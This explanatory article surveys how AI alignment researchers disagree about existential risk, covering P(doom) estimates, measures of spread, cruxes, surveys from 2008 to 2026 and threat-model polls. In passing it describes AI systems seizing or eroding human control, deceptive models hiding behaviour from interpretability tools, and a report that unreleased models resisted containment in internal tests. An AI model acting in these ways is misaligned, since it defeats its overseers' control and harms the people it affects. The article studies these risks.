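# Surveys, crux maps and formal models of disagreement among AI alignment researchers

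## What do these efforts measure, and how did they begin?

AI alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers or users intend. It is part of AI safety research, which also includes work on governance (the laws, company rules and international agreements that might keep AI development from going wrong). Many people in the field took up the work because they think advanced AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. They disagree about how likely such a catastrophe is, how it would happen, when AI systems capable of causing it will arrive (their "timelines"), and which research would make it less likely.

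These disputes are connected. Someone who expects a single AI system to overtake all others within weeks will want safety methods that work on the first attempt, while someone who expects decades of gradual change may put more hope in regulation and in fixing faults as they appear. Each has a threat model, a step-by-step account of how AI would lead to catastrophe, and much of their disagreement about research follows from the differences between these models.

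### P(doom) and the spread of answers

The most quoted figure is P(doom), an informal name for the probability a person assigns to AI causing an existential catastrophe. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, wrote on X that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. The journalist Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, complained that the percentage made a wild claim seem scientific. Such a number is easily separated from its time frame. Shortly after quoting Hubinger's ten-year horizon, Shendruk herself restates it as 2030.

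Scribner (2026) gathered more of these figures in *Here's how AI could kill us all*. The safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has said 99.99%, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei 10% to 25%, and Elon Musk around 20%. Yann LeCun, a prominent sceptic, says any estimate is a wild guess and considers doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Some of the gap arises because "doom" means extinction to some speakers and the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control to others. But LeCun and Yampolskiy would disagree under any definition. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who gives 10% to 20%, told CNN that people who offer such numbers are reporting a gut feeling.

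Nobody can calculate P(doom) by counting past cases. In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) distinguish probabilities based on observed frequencies from Bayesian ones, which express how strongly a person believes something and which that person should revise as evidence comes in. P(doom) is Bayesian, and because there is so little evidence to revise it, each estimate depends mostly on a starting guess that differs from person to person.

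The spread of a group's answers, called dispersion, matters as much as their middle. An invented example has two groups of five answers each, all in percent.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 8, 9, 10, 11, 12 | 1, 4, 10, 45, 90 |
| Median | 10 | 10 |
| Mean | 10 | 30 |
| Interquartile range | 9 to 11 (2 points) | 4 to 45 (41 points) |
| Standard deviation | 1.4 points | 33.9 points |
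| Full range | 8 to 12 | 1 to 90 |

The median is the middle answer when the answers are sorted, and it is 10% for both groups. The interquartile range (IQR) is the range covering the middle half of the answers; with five answers, a common convention is that it runs from the second to the fourth. The standard deviation is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. A newspaper that printed only the median would make the two groups look identical, although a minister's choice of whom to ask for advice matters a great deal in group B and hardly at all in group A.

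The measures of spread also have limits. If the most worried member of group B lowered their answer from 90% to 50%, the standard deviation would fall to about 21 points and the IQR would not change. Neither measure shows whether people have split into camps or are spread evenly along the scale; only the individual answers show that. Percentage points also understate differences at the low end. Answers of 1% and 10% are only nine points apart, but someone who answers 10% thinks the danger is ten times as great as someone who answers 1% does.

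### What makes a claim a crux

Dispersion measures how far apart people's views are, but not why they differ. To find out why, researchers look for cruxes. A crux is a claim such that someone who changed their mind about it would also change their conclusion.

Suppose two researchers disagree about whether AI capabilities will jump suddenly. Each one's P(doom) is then a weighted average:

P(doom) = P(jump) × P(doom if jump) + P(no jump) × P(doom if no jump)

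Suppose both researchers think doom has a 40% chance after a jump and a 5% chance without one. The first thinks a jump is 80% likely, which gives a P(doom) of 33%. The second thinks it is 10% likely, which gives 8.5%. They disagree only about how likely the jump is, so if they learned for certain whether it was coming, they would have the same P(doom).

In a different version of the example, both give the jump a 50% chance, but the first puts the chance of doom at 60% after a jump and 6% without one, while the second puts it at 15% and 2%. Their totals are again 33% and 8.5%, but this time news of a jump would leave them at 60% and 15%, further apart than before. They disagree about how dangerous a powerful system would be, and evidence about the speed of progress won't settle that. Asking only for P(doom) would have produced the same two answers in both cases.

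### Surveys, maps and models

Researchers have used surveys, crux maps and formal models to study disagreement about AI alignment. A survey puts the same questions to many people. The answers can give a median and a spread, show differences between groups, and show change over time if researchers repeat the survey with the same wording. They reveal little about people's reasons unless the survey includes questions about them, and they depend on who was invited, who replied and how the questions were worded.

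A crux map is a diagram that shows the disputed hypotheses in a debate and how each affects the others. Similarly, in a structured debate, people who disagree talk through the argument claim by claim. This is sometimes done as an adversarial collaboration, a study in which opponents work together to find what divides them. Both methods can reveal a hidden assumption that the two sides don't share. Neither shows how many researchers hold each view, and both are limited to claims already selected by whoever draws the map or picks the debaters.

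Probability models break the path to catastrophe into steps, assign each step a probability assuming the earlier ones have happened, and multiply the probabilities. Anyone using such a model has to say where the risk comes from. Multiplying also magnifies modest differences. Across four steps, a person who says 90% each time ends at 66%, while one who says 70% ends at 24%. Beard and colleagues describe a case from another field, in which two sets of researchers used the same simple model to estimate the risk that laboratory work on influenza would start a global pandemic. Their results were more than seven orders of magnitude apart. Because they shared a model, the difference had to come from the numbers they put into it.

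They reviewed 67 published estimates for 13 kinds of hazard and judged the methods behind them on rigour, handling of uncertainty, accessibility and usefulness. They found no single best method, but wanted wider use of structured elicitation such as the Delphi technique, in which experts answer, see the group's responses, and answer again. They also found that existential risk researchers often kept citing poorly made estimates when sounder ones existed.

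### The 2008 conference survey

In July 2008, participants at the Global Catastrophic Risk Conference in Oxford filled in an informal questionnaire, an early attempt to put numbers on expert opinion about AI and extinction. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reported the results. Participants gave their best guesses at the chance that various disasters would kill at least a million people, kill at least a billion, or cause human extinction before 2100. For superintelligent AI, the median estimates were 10%, 5% and 5% respectively. Only molecular nanotechnology weapons had an equally high median for extinction. The median was 4% for all wars combined, 2% for the single worst engineered pandemic and 1% for nuclear war. For extinction from any cause, it was 19%.

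The median estimate for nuclear war falls from 10% for a billion deaths to 1% for extinction, while the median for AI is 5% for both. Participants seem to have thought that an AI disaster large enough to kill a billion people would probably cause extinction, although medians taken separately for each question cannot prove this.

Sandberg and Bostrom rightly asked readers to treat the results cautiously. They left out blank answers, some of which may have meant "zero", so the medians may be too high. They did not report the number of respondents, all of whom had chosen to attend a conference about catastrophe. They also warned of unpacking bias, the tendency to judge an event more likely when someone spells out the ways it could happen. They did plot every answer as a dot, so readers could see the spread behind each median.

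The questionnaire also covered only deaths. Its 5% figure is therefore narrower than P(doom) as defined above, because it excludes futures in which people survive under the permanent control of machines. The questionnaire included the likelihood of a disaster but not how it would happen, an omission that may have seemed minor in 2008.

### The arguments multiply

The fullest published case for worrying about AI was Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which built on an argument from Eliezer Yudkowsky's earlier essays. In the standard story, one AI system rapidly becomes far more capable than anything else, its makers give it a simple goal, and it pursues that goal in ways they never intended and cannot stop. In *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, a talk at a conference of the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good, Garfinkel (2018) argued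 that this literature was thin. He said that it relied on toy examples and abstract concepts, that most of it predated the rise of deep learning, and that hardly any sceptical experts had written a point-by-point reply. He had also found that people working in AI safety often gave other reasons for their concern, many of them unpublished. He warned of "justification drift", in which a community's interest in AI stays constant while its reasons keep changing, which may be a sign of motivated reasoning.

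Richard Ngo came back from a safety conference in early 2019 with the same impression. In *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019) he listed six arguments, and held that a person could believe any one of them without the others:

- A superintelligent system will maximise some goal, nobody can write down human values precisely enough to serve as that goal, and the system will seize control before anyone can correct it.
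- Even with a perfect description of the right goal, nobody knows how to build a system that actually adopts it.
- AI systems much like present ones will gradually take over the economy, and competition will punish anyone who slows down to align them.
- No human being's values are sound enough to steer the far future, so an AI that faithfully carries them out is not safe either.
- People will use AI to make weapons or to entrench tyranny, or will cause a disaster with it by mistake.
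- AI will change the world so much that trying to influence the outcome is worthwhile, whatever the details turn out to be.

Ngo called the proliferation of arguments weak evidence against their quality, because it is somewhat suspicious when a field's reasons change but its conclusion does not. But people who worried about nuclear weapons before anyone had built one could have given equally mixed reasons, and they would have been right to worry. The count of six is also uncertain, since Ngo later came to see the first three arguments, and a strong version of the last, as facets of one argument.

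Adamczewski (2019), in *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, traced how the change came about. The case in *Superintelligence* depends on a discontinuity, a sudden jump in one system's capabilities. Without it, it is hard to see how a single system could gain a decisive advantage, or why people could not learn to align AI by trial and error on weaker systems first. Paul Christiano and Katja Grace had argued for concern about alignment without assuming a jump. Others had moved to risks that have little to do with alignment, such as misuse, war between great powers, or competition that slowly erodes human values. These newer arguments were generally less detailed than the original, and Adamczewski found it unclear which of them motivated the people working on AI risk. One reader replied that many who prepare for a sudden jump think it less likely than not, but prepare because it would be so bad.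 If that is right, a researcher's choice of project does not reliably show what the researcher expects to happen.

*Thoughts on Ben Garfinkel's "How sure are we about this AI stuff?"*, a reply to the 2018 talk, called for a clearer statement of the case for AI risk and of how arguments about it can proceed. Others soon tried to provide this, with a diagram of the key hypotheses in 2019 and a survey of safety researchers about catastrophe scenarios in 2020. Philosophers have since filled some of the gap that Garfinkel complained of. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in *Artificial Intelligence*, review two influential arguments for catastrophic risk, and Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, review arguments against existential risk.

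### What depends on the answer

Funding and career changes came before these efforts. In an interview, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), Garfinkel said he would not feel comfortable advocating millions of dollars for the field, or telling large numbers of people to change jobs, if the whole case rested on the newer blog posts. Both were already happening. He still favoured expanding the field because plausible ways to improve the long-term future are rare and few people were working on this one.

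The stakes are so large that even small probabilities matter a great deal. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Gowers (2026) describes how Jacob Tsimerman gave up mathematical research for AI safety just after winning a Fields Medal, then set up an institute to bring in other mathematicians. Gowers notes that if their work lowered the chance of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would exceed eight million. By this reasoning, the decision to do such work depends much less on whether the risk is 5% or 50% than on whether the work reduces it at all, which researchers also disagree about.

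The level of risk matters more for policy, since a government has to weigh a precaution against its cost. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that the available estimates are not good enough for this purpose. Forecasters usually start from a reference class, a set of past events similar to the one in question. Insurers have a good one for car accidents, where estimates might vary by 20% depending on the data chosen. Political events fit their reference classes less well, and the choice of class ultimately rests on the analyst's intuition. Beard and colleagues accept that the evidence is poor, but argue that nobody can set priorities among risks without trying to quantify them. The objection about unreliability is strong against using a median P(doom) in a cost-benefit calculation. It is weaker against measuring the spread of estimates, which a government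 can use to judge whether the advice it gets would change with the adviser.

Reports of what "experts say" can obscure how many experts agree. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. The headline doesn't mention the rest. Campaigners also compile quotations, as in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, which includes warnings from Ilya Sutskever, formerly chief scientist of OpenAI, and Jan Leike of Anthropic. Such a list shows that some very well-informed people are worried, but not what share of their colleagues agree.

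Even a large majority may be weaker evidence than its size suggests. In the online discussion *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, a participant asked Garfinkel whether people in effective altruism had deferred to one another about AI risk. If fifty researchers took their estimates from the same two or three authors, their agreement adds little evidence beyond those authors' arguments.

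## How much risk do AI safety leaders see now, and how far apart are they?

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security surveyed its attendees before they met. The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity, runs this small gathering for people who lead work on existential risk. Fifty-nine attendees let the organisers publish their answers. The organisers acknowledged that this sample was selected twice, first by invitation and then by consent to publication. Those who kept their answers private may have thought differently. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, wrote most of the published summary, and the organisers checked its claims by hand.

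The main question was "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" The survey also covered the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system able to do most of the work people do.

| | Respondents | Median | Mean | Interquartile range | Full range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or disempowerment before 2100 | 59 | 25% | 34% | 14% to 50% | 5% to 95% |
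| Year by which AGI has a 50% chance | 59 | 2033 | 2034 | 2031 to 2036 | 2027 to 2045 |
| Year by which AGI has a 25% chance | 48 | 2030 | 2030 | 2028 to 2031 | 2026 to 2040 |

Respondents' estimates of the risk of catastrophe ranged from 5% to 95%. The most common answers were between 20% and 29%, with a second cluster at 50% and above. Nine people, 15% of the sample, answered 70% or more, which pulls the mean well above the median. The mean of the other fifty answers is at most about 28%.

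### What the risk question covered

The question did not mention AI. One respondent wrote that most of their probability came from the indirect effects of technology, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. The 25% is therefore not quite a median P(doom), although most of this audience probably had AI mainly in mind. *"Existential risk from AI" survey results* describes an earlier survey, from 2021, that asked about AI directly in two separate questions. The closest match to the 25% in the 2008 Oxford questionnaire is the 19% median for extinction from any cause, but that question covered only deaths and different people answered it, so we can't conclude from the two figures that worry has grown.

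Respondents also disagreed about what disempowerment means. One did not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence, even if humans as they exist today were gone. Another excluded a deliberate handover to successors, possibly AIs, that kept many human values. A third put the chance of extinction alone below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they said might not be bad.

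One person's answer can vary greatly depending on which outcome they are estimating. In the online discussion of the results, a safety researcher put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35%. The researcher mostly accepted an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt, who also works on AI safety, that a takeover would lead to human extinction about a quarter of the time. Together, these estimates imply about a 9% chance of a takeover that leads to extinction, though the extinction could come much later because Greenblatt allows up to 300 years for it. Someone with these views could answer "35%" or "9%" depending on which outcome they had in mind. Separate questions on extinction and disempowerment would have shown how much of the range from 5% to 95% comes from such differences.

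### When attendees expect AGI

The organisers defined AGI as an AI system, or a collection of systems, that can fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy. A role counts once someone could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than human workers, even if no employer has adopted them. 22% of respondents gave AGI at least a 50% chance of arriving by 2030, and 73% gave it at least that chance by 2035.

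Some respondents said they gave later dates because the question included manual work, such as building and barbering, which requires a body. One would have given a date one to three years earlier if the question had covered only work done on a computer. Another pointed out that many arguments for slow change concern how quickly businesses adopt AI, which the definition excludes.

Respondents who expected AGI later tended to give somewhat lower estimates of risk, but the relationship was weak. The correlation was −0.25, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no linear relationship. A linear fit based on AGI dates would therefore account for about 6% of the variation in risk estimates. With only 59 answers, a correlation at least this strong would occur by chance about 6% of the time if the two were unrelated.

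The weak link between AGI timelines and risk makes sense because the risk question covered the period up to 2100. Nobody's 50% date for AGI was later than 2045, so everyone's central forecast left at least 55 years for AGI to go wrong. An earlier date raises the risk mainly if it gives people less time to prepare. Most of the gap between a 5% answer and a 95% answer must come from something else, such as different views of how hard powerful AI is to control or different readings of the question.

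### Where attendees wanted more effort

The organisers then asked whether people working on existential risk should, "on the current margin", direct more or fewer resources to various dangers and fields. Respondents chose from five options, scored from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more").

Respondents most clearly supported work on AI-enabled human takeover, in which people use AI to seize and keep power, for example by setting up a permanent authoritarian state. This work had a mean score of +0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more or much more of it. "Better futures" work, which aims to make the long-term future good rather than only ensure survival, scored +0.51. Work on misaligned AI takeover, the main danger in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, scored −0.14.

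The question's wording explains some of that last figure, which looks startling for a gathering of people worried about AI. "On the margin" refers to the next bit of money or effort, given what the field already spends. One critic guessed that some attendees imagined a growing budget and voted for more of everything, while others imagined a fixed budget, in which more for one cause means less for another. Suppose ten people all think that human takeover and takeover by misaligned AI are both serious, and that human takeover is more neglected. Five imagine a growing budget and give +1 to both. The other five imagine a fixed budget and give +1 to human takeover and −1 to misaligned AI. Misaligned AI then averages zero, although all ten hold the same views.

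The overall result also combines two groups that disagreed. Respondents who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more work on misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned substantially towards less. Confusion about the margin would explain this only if the two groups had read the question differently. More plausibly, someone who expects AGI within six years sees little time left to solve a technical problem, while someone who expects it in 2040 thinks the existing research effort may be enough. When these leaders expect AGI therefore seems to affect what they want done more than how much danger they see.

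In another question, 58 respondents each chose up to three of 14 sub-fields that most needed significantly more resources. The leading choices were advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and US-China relations. Technical AI safety research came tenth with 15%, below the roughly 21% that each sub-field would have received if everyone had picked three at random. The question was about where to add resources, and technical safety already has a good deal, so the low score doesn't mean that attendees thought technical work unimportant. One respondent wanted to prepare for a serious but survivable AI incident so that it would lead to a strong public response. Another thought that most safety fellowships worked as internship programmes for the AI companies, and wanted the field to recruit more experienced people who could start organisations.

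Attendees also wrote memos for one another. The organisers found broad agreement that the field is shorter of talent than of money, and that voluntary safety commitments need independent oversight. Attendees disagreed about how well alignment is going. Some thought that alignment might be solvable and that developers had substantially reduced the worrying behaviour seen in recent models. Others thought that current models are misaligned in ways that would be catastrophic in more capable ones. They also disagreed about whether handing alignment research over to AI systems is a workable strategy or only a hope. These are the organisers' impressions, and they did not report how many attendees held each view.

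### The dispute over the sample

The critic who raised the problem with the margin also objected to the sample. The critic said the organisers had invited people partly because they shared the outlook of one intellectual cluster, centred on effective altruism and two of its hubs, the Constellation research centre in Berkeley and Trajan House in Oxford. The organisers had then polled attendees after giving them a reading list in which prominent members of the cluster argued for more attention to AI-enabled human takeover, and had presented the result as the views of the field's leaders. The critic guessed that the cluster accounts for perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety.

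An organiser accepted that the event selects for people focused on existential risk, and that some attendees answered the survey after reading the memos. But the organiser thought many had probably answered before opening the memos, though without full data on this. The organisers highlighted particular memos only at the start and soon ranked memos by attendees' votes, and some of the highlighted memos then received fewer votes than others. The organiser had also heard disagreement about how the field divides its resources before planning the survey.

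A second critic listed five groups that care about existential risk and fall outside the cluster:

- people around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded;
- the campaigners of Pause AI;
- academic machine-learning researchers;
- researchers who study safety as a social and political problem, or as one of many interacting AI systems;
- people around Anthropic, who tend to view racing to build advanced AI more favourably.

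An attendee replied that about two and a half of the five had decent representation. The second critic cared more about seniority, arguing that each group has only a few real leaders and that a summit this large averages their answers with those of many other people. The critic thought a better check would be whether the organisers had invited the sharpest critics of the consensus from each group, and guessed that the summit would get a middling score.

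These objections most weaken the finding on human takeover. The reading list promoted that conclusion, and without a record of who answered before reading it, we can't tell how much it changed the votes. The finding that leaders are far apart on risk holds up much better. Their answers ranged from 5% to 95%, even though the organisers may have picked people for their similar views. A broader sample would probably have included people below 5%, since many machine-learning authors and forecasters have given much lower estimates in other surveys.

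The close agreement on AGI dates is less secure. Half of the 50% dates fell within a five-year span, but some of that closeness probably reflects who chooses this work. Someone who thinks AGI is a century away has little reason to make a career of preventing its dangers. People who worry mainly about the harms of present-day AI often call themselves AI ethicists, and few of them would attend a summit on existential security.

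### Disagreement between people and doubt within one person

Another reader argued that the survey understated how uncertain AGI dates are, and cited the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. In January 2026 one of its forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave a 10% chance that superintelligence would arrive by 2027 and a 90% chance that it would arrive by 2195. His colleague Eli Lifland's dates for the same probabilities were 2028 and 2165. Both ranges are much wider than the five years in the survey.

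The two figures measure different things, as a safety researcher pointed out in reply. Kokotajlo's 168 years describe one person's uncertainty. The survey's five years describe how far apart people's middle dates are, and each of those people may be very unsure. If ten forecasters all gave 2033 as their middle date, the spread between them would be zero, even if each had a range as wide as Kokotajlo's. The survey shows only a little about uncertainty within individuals, through its median answers of 2030 for a 25% chance and 2033 for a 50% chance. It did not ask for a 90% date, which is where Kokotajlo's long delay appears.

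The distinction also applies to the risk estimates. A person who says 50% is as unsure as possible about the outcome, while a person who says 0% or 100% has no doubt at all. Imagine a group in which everyone says 50%, and a second in which half say 0% and half say 100%. Both average 50%, but in the first group everyone is unsure and nobody disagrees, while in the second everyone is sure and they disagree completely. If p is each person's probability and m is the group's mean, the total uncertainty about the outcome, measured as a variance, splits into two parts:

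m × (1 − m) = average of p × (1 − p) + variance of p

The first term on the right is doubt within individuals, and the second is disagreement between them. For the summit respondents, m is 0.341 and the standard deviation of their answers is 0.242, so the total of 0.225 consists of 0.166 from doubt and 0.059 from disagreement. Disagreement makes up only about a quarter of the uncertainty, even though the answers varied widely. If the respondents had all agreed on 34%, the disagreement would have disappeared but the total would have stayed the same.

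A single percentage also doesn't show how much evidence supports it. Axios noted in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) that inside an AI lab, a P(doom) of 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. Someone else might say 10% after years of study and be unlikely to change their estimate. To distinguish the two, a survey would have to ask what could change the respondent's estimate, and by how much.

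### Later polls and reports from the laboratories

The summit survey is ten months old, and AI has advanced a great deal since then. In 2026 an unreleased version of Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a math problem open for more than 150 years. Views of the risk may have changed, but the later polls didn't measure them.

The research group Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML) polled 14 researchers privately and then opened its questions to readers of an online forum, who cast 1,444 votes on 15 statements about alignment. The scale ran from −5 (strong disagreement) to +5 (strong agreement). The researchers were most divided on whether, at the margin, work on s-risks (risks of suffering on a vast scale) is more important than work on existential risks. They leaned towards agreement, at +1.2, but the standard deviation was 3.2, almost exactly what it would be if answers were spread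 evenly over the whole scale. Forum readers leaned towards disagreement, at −1.2.

The two groups also differed on whether deceptive AI systems will be able to hide unwanted behaviour from mechanistic interpretability tools, which researchers use to examine a model's internal workings. Most forum readers (84%) agreed, while the panel was close to neutral, at +0.4. Some panellists said it would depend on details such as how developers train the model. CaML warned that its panel was probably more interested in animal welfare and s-risks than alignment researchers generally are. It also could not tell firm moderates from people who were unsure, because both might choose the middle of the scale.

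Anthropic has surveyed its own staff about what AI will be able to do. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared their answers with those of US adults and found that 91% of staff, against 39% of the public, expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. The samples were 1,334 employees and 10,980 adults, according to *How AI Is Reshaping Work* (Zhou, 2026). More than half of the staff expected AI to be capable of at least four-fifths of their present job by 2030, compared with 5% of US workers. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own job also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. The two groups seem to disagree much more about what AI will be able to do than about the effects those abilities would have. Whether the same is true of catastrophic risk is unknown. Anthropic's staff are also not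 a sample of safety researchers, since many of them do other work.

In July 2026, AI lab employees published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved a copy of the list of signatories that day. Of the 1,134 signatories, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta, and 267 signed anonymously. Fortune (2026) reported more than 1,200 the next day. Like the campaigners' collections of quotations, the list can't show what share of colleagues agree. It is also little evidence of how much risk the signatories see, because someone with a P(doom) of 2% and someone at 60% could both reasonably want the means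 to slow AI down.

Public statements by individuals are hard to convert into a P(doom) when they are conditional. Paul Christiano, who formerly led alignment work at OpenAI and joined its board in September, wrote that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently. Axios quoted this alongside other people's percentages, but converting it into an overall probability would also require an estimate of how likely alignment is to improve in time.

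The most alarming account of opinion inside the labs is a news article, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), based on more than two dozen sources who knew of the companies' internal debates. The sources said that many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release their most powerful models, which have been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. "Many" doesn't specify a proportion, and people who talk to a reporter may be more worried than colleagues who don't. The employees' fear also concerns the release of particular models, not the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100.

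Some of Mills's sources thought the control problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. The summit's attendees had similarly disagreed about how well alignment is going. Staff at the companies were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that it had delayed the start of training for a recent model to allow more time for security.

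## Which threats and research directions do safety researchers disagree about?

Two researchers who both put the risk of catastrophe at 25% may have different threat models. In August 2020 three researchers ran an online survey to find out which threats their colleagues took most seriously. They wrote to 135 people, mostly at leading AI safety and governance organisations, and 75 replied.

### Five ways to a catastrophe

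The organisers asked respondents to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to divide the probability among five scenarios and an "other" option.

- **Superintelligence.** A single AI system with goals hostile to humanity quickly becomes capable of taking over the world, and the future contains very little of what people value. This is the story in Bostrom's book.
- **Influence-seeking AIs.** Training accidentally produces many AI systems that seek influence. Once they are capable enough they fail catastrophically, and humans die out or permanently lose all influence over the future. The scenario comes from the second part of *What failure looks like*, an essay by Paul Christiano.
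- **Easy-to-measure goals.** AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of the ones people care about, and humans permanently lose some of their influence over the future. This is the first part of the same essay.
- **War.** Developments in AI worsen a war between humans, who cause the catastrophe through their own deliberate acts, for example with nuclear or AI-enabled weapons.
- **Misuse.** One or more people or groups intentionally use AI in a way that causes the catastrophe, outside a war of that kind.

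Supposing that the catastrophe has happened separates the question of what form it would take from the question of how likely it is. Two people with P(doom)s of 2% and 60% could both say that, given a catastrophe, there is a 20% chance that misuse caused it. The first would then put the overall chance of a catastrophe through misuse at 0.4%, and the second at 12%.

The scenarios overlap, so the organisers set rules for sorting them. They asked respondents to leave a future out of "easy-to-measure goals" if AI systems first pursued such goals and later seized control. A respondent may therefore have given that scenario a low figure because they expected this kind of failure to lead to something worse.

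The median answers for the five scenarios were nearly equal, at between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other" was 20%. Individual answers varied widely. For the superintelligence scenario, a quarter of respondents answered 5% or less and a quarter answered 20% or more. The interquartile ranges for the six options were between 15 and 31 points wide. Every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more.

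The organisers also reported that 96% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least one scenario, 89% to at least two and 64% to at least three. These figures show that most individuals thought some scenarios much less likely than others, but not that respondents disagreed with each other. If all 75 people had given the same six answers (40%, 20%, 10%, 10%, 10% and 10%), all three figures would have been 100%. The interquartile ranges and the extreme answers do show that people favoured different scenarios.

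Respondents disagreed with each other and were also unsure of their own answers. They rated their confidence on a scale from 0 (answers chosen at random) to 6 (as certain as one would be about a fair die), and the median was 2.

The organisers found only weak correlations between the answers for different scenarios, so the field did not divide neatly into people who fear AI systems and people who fear other people. They had asked respondents to skip any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour, which may have hidden stronger links. The median respondent gave a total of 50% to the three scenarios in which misaligned AI systems take or erode human control.

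The 20% for "other" is surprisingly high, because people tend to underestimate a catch-all category when its contents aren't listed. Some respondents described what they had in mind, and most of those scenarios had no public write-up. Sixty-nine percent said they had lowered their estimate for the superintelligence scenario since their first year in the field. They may have done so without doubting Bostrom's argument, because the six options share a fixed total, and a researcher who became more worried about war would have had to lower another estimate.

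### Threats in later studies

A much larger study also found no single dominant fear. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts on AI risk in 37 countries from September to November 2025. The group was broader than the alignment field and included policy advisers, technologists and governance specialists. Each expert picked the three risks, out of 24, that worried them most for the next five years. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of the experts, followed by the centralisation of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). The top risk's share was only about twice the 12.5% expected from random picking.

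The study used three rounds of the Delphi technique and shared the experts' answers and reasons, which should remove disagreements caused by misreading a definition or missing an argument. The experts still differed sharply over how likely catastrophic outcomes are. Saeri and colleagues found more disagreement about misalignment, dangerous capabilities and the centralisation of power than about risks such as cybercrime, where past cases offer some guidance.

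On average, experts put the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities by 2030 at 21.5% if companies and governments did nothing new. A catastrophe meant at least a million deaths or $100 billion in damage, so the figure is not a P(doom). The category also combines threats that the 2020 survey separated. It includes AI systems that help malicious people, systems that pursue their own goals, and systems that fail, so two experts could both rate it as very dangerous without sharing a threat model.

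The ranking also depended on who was judging. Experts estimated probabilities only for risks they knew well, but chose their top three concerns from the whole list. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among the top concerns but twentieth for severity. They may worry more about dangers outside their speciality, or care about harms that the severity scale left out.

In *Big Picture AI Safety*, which the research organisation FAR AI published in 2024, respondents most often described an existential disaster as a takeover by unaligned AI. Some rejected the assumptions behind that account, and others were more concerned about instability, extreme inequality, the collapse of human institutions or a gradual loss of human power. A technique that keeps one model obedient would do little about extreme inequality. The remedies respondents proposed included technical solutions, sensible regulation, a basic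 science of AI and a stronger safety mindset among AI researchers.

### What researchers think their colleagues think

Researchers can also be wrong about what others in the field believe. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* describes an attempt to measure this in early 2024. AE Studio, a company that works on what it calls neglected approaches to alignment, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers and, separately, about 250 people in effective altruism.

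Respondents rated each statement about the field twice on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", first in the form "I think X" and later in the form "I think the community believes X". Suppose three of ten researchers agree that AGI will arrive within five years and seven disagree, but eight of the ten say that the community agrees. Those eight have misjudged their colleagues, and several people in the majority probably think they are in the minority.

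The design tests whether researchers know the community's average view, but it is less useful for testing whether they know how divided the community is, because each person gives a single prediction for the whole field. If half of the researchers strongly agreed with a statement and half strongly disagreed, a respondent who knew this might still choose the middle option, which nobody held. AE Studio suggested that a later version could let people predict the full distribution of answers.

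Respondents predicted the popularity of research directions very well. They were most enthusiastic about evaluations, which test what a model can do or tends to do, and about interpretability. Methods for controlling a model's behaviour, such as removing deception or editing the model, came next. Respondents were less keen on having AI systems solve alignment themselves, and least keen on theoretical work, such as designs that can be proved safe.

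Respondents were much worse at predicting views on two other questions. Most did not expect AGI within five years, but thought their colleagues did. Most also disagreed that alignment research and progress in AI capabilities are mutually exclusive, and that researchers should avoid alignment work that might advance capabilities. They expected the community to agree with both statements. Two respondents found the capabilities questions unclear, which may explain part of the gap.

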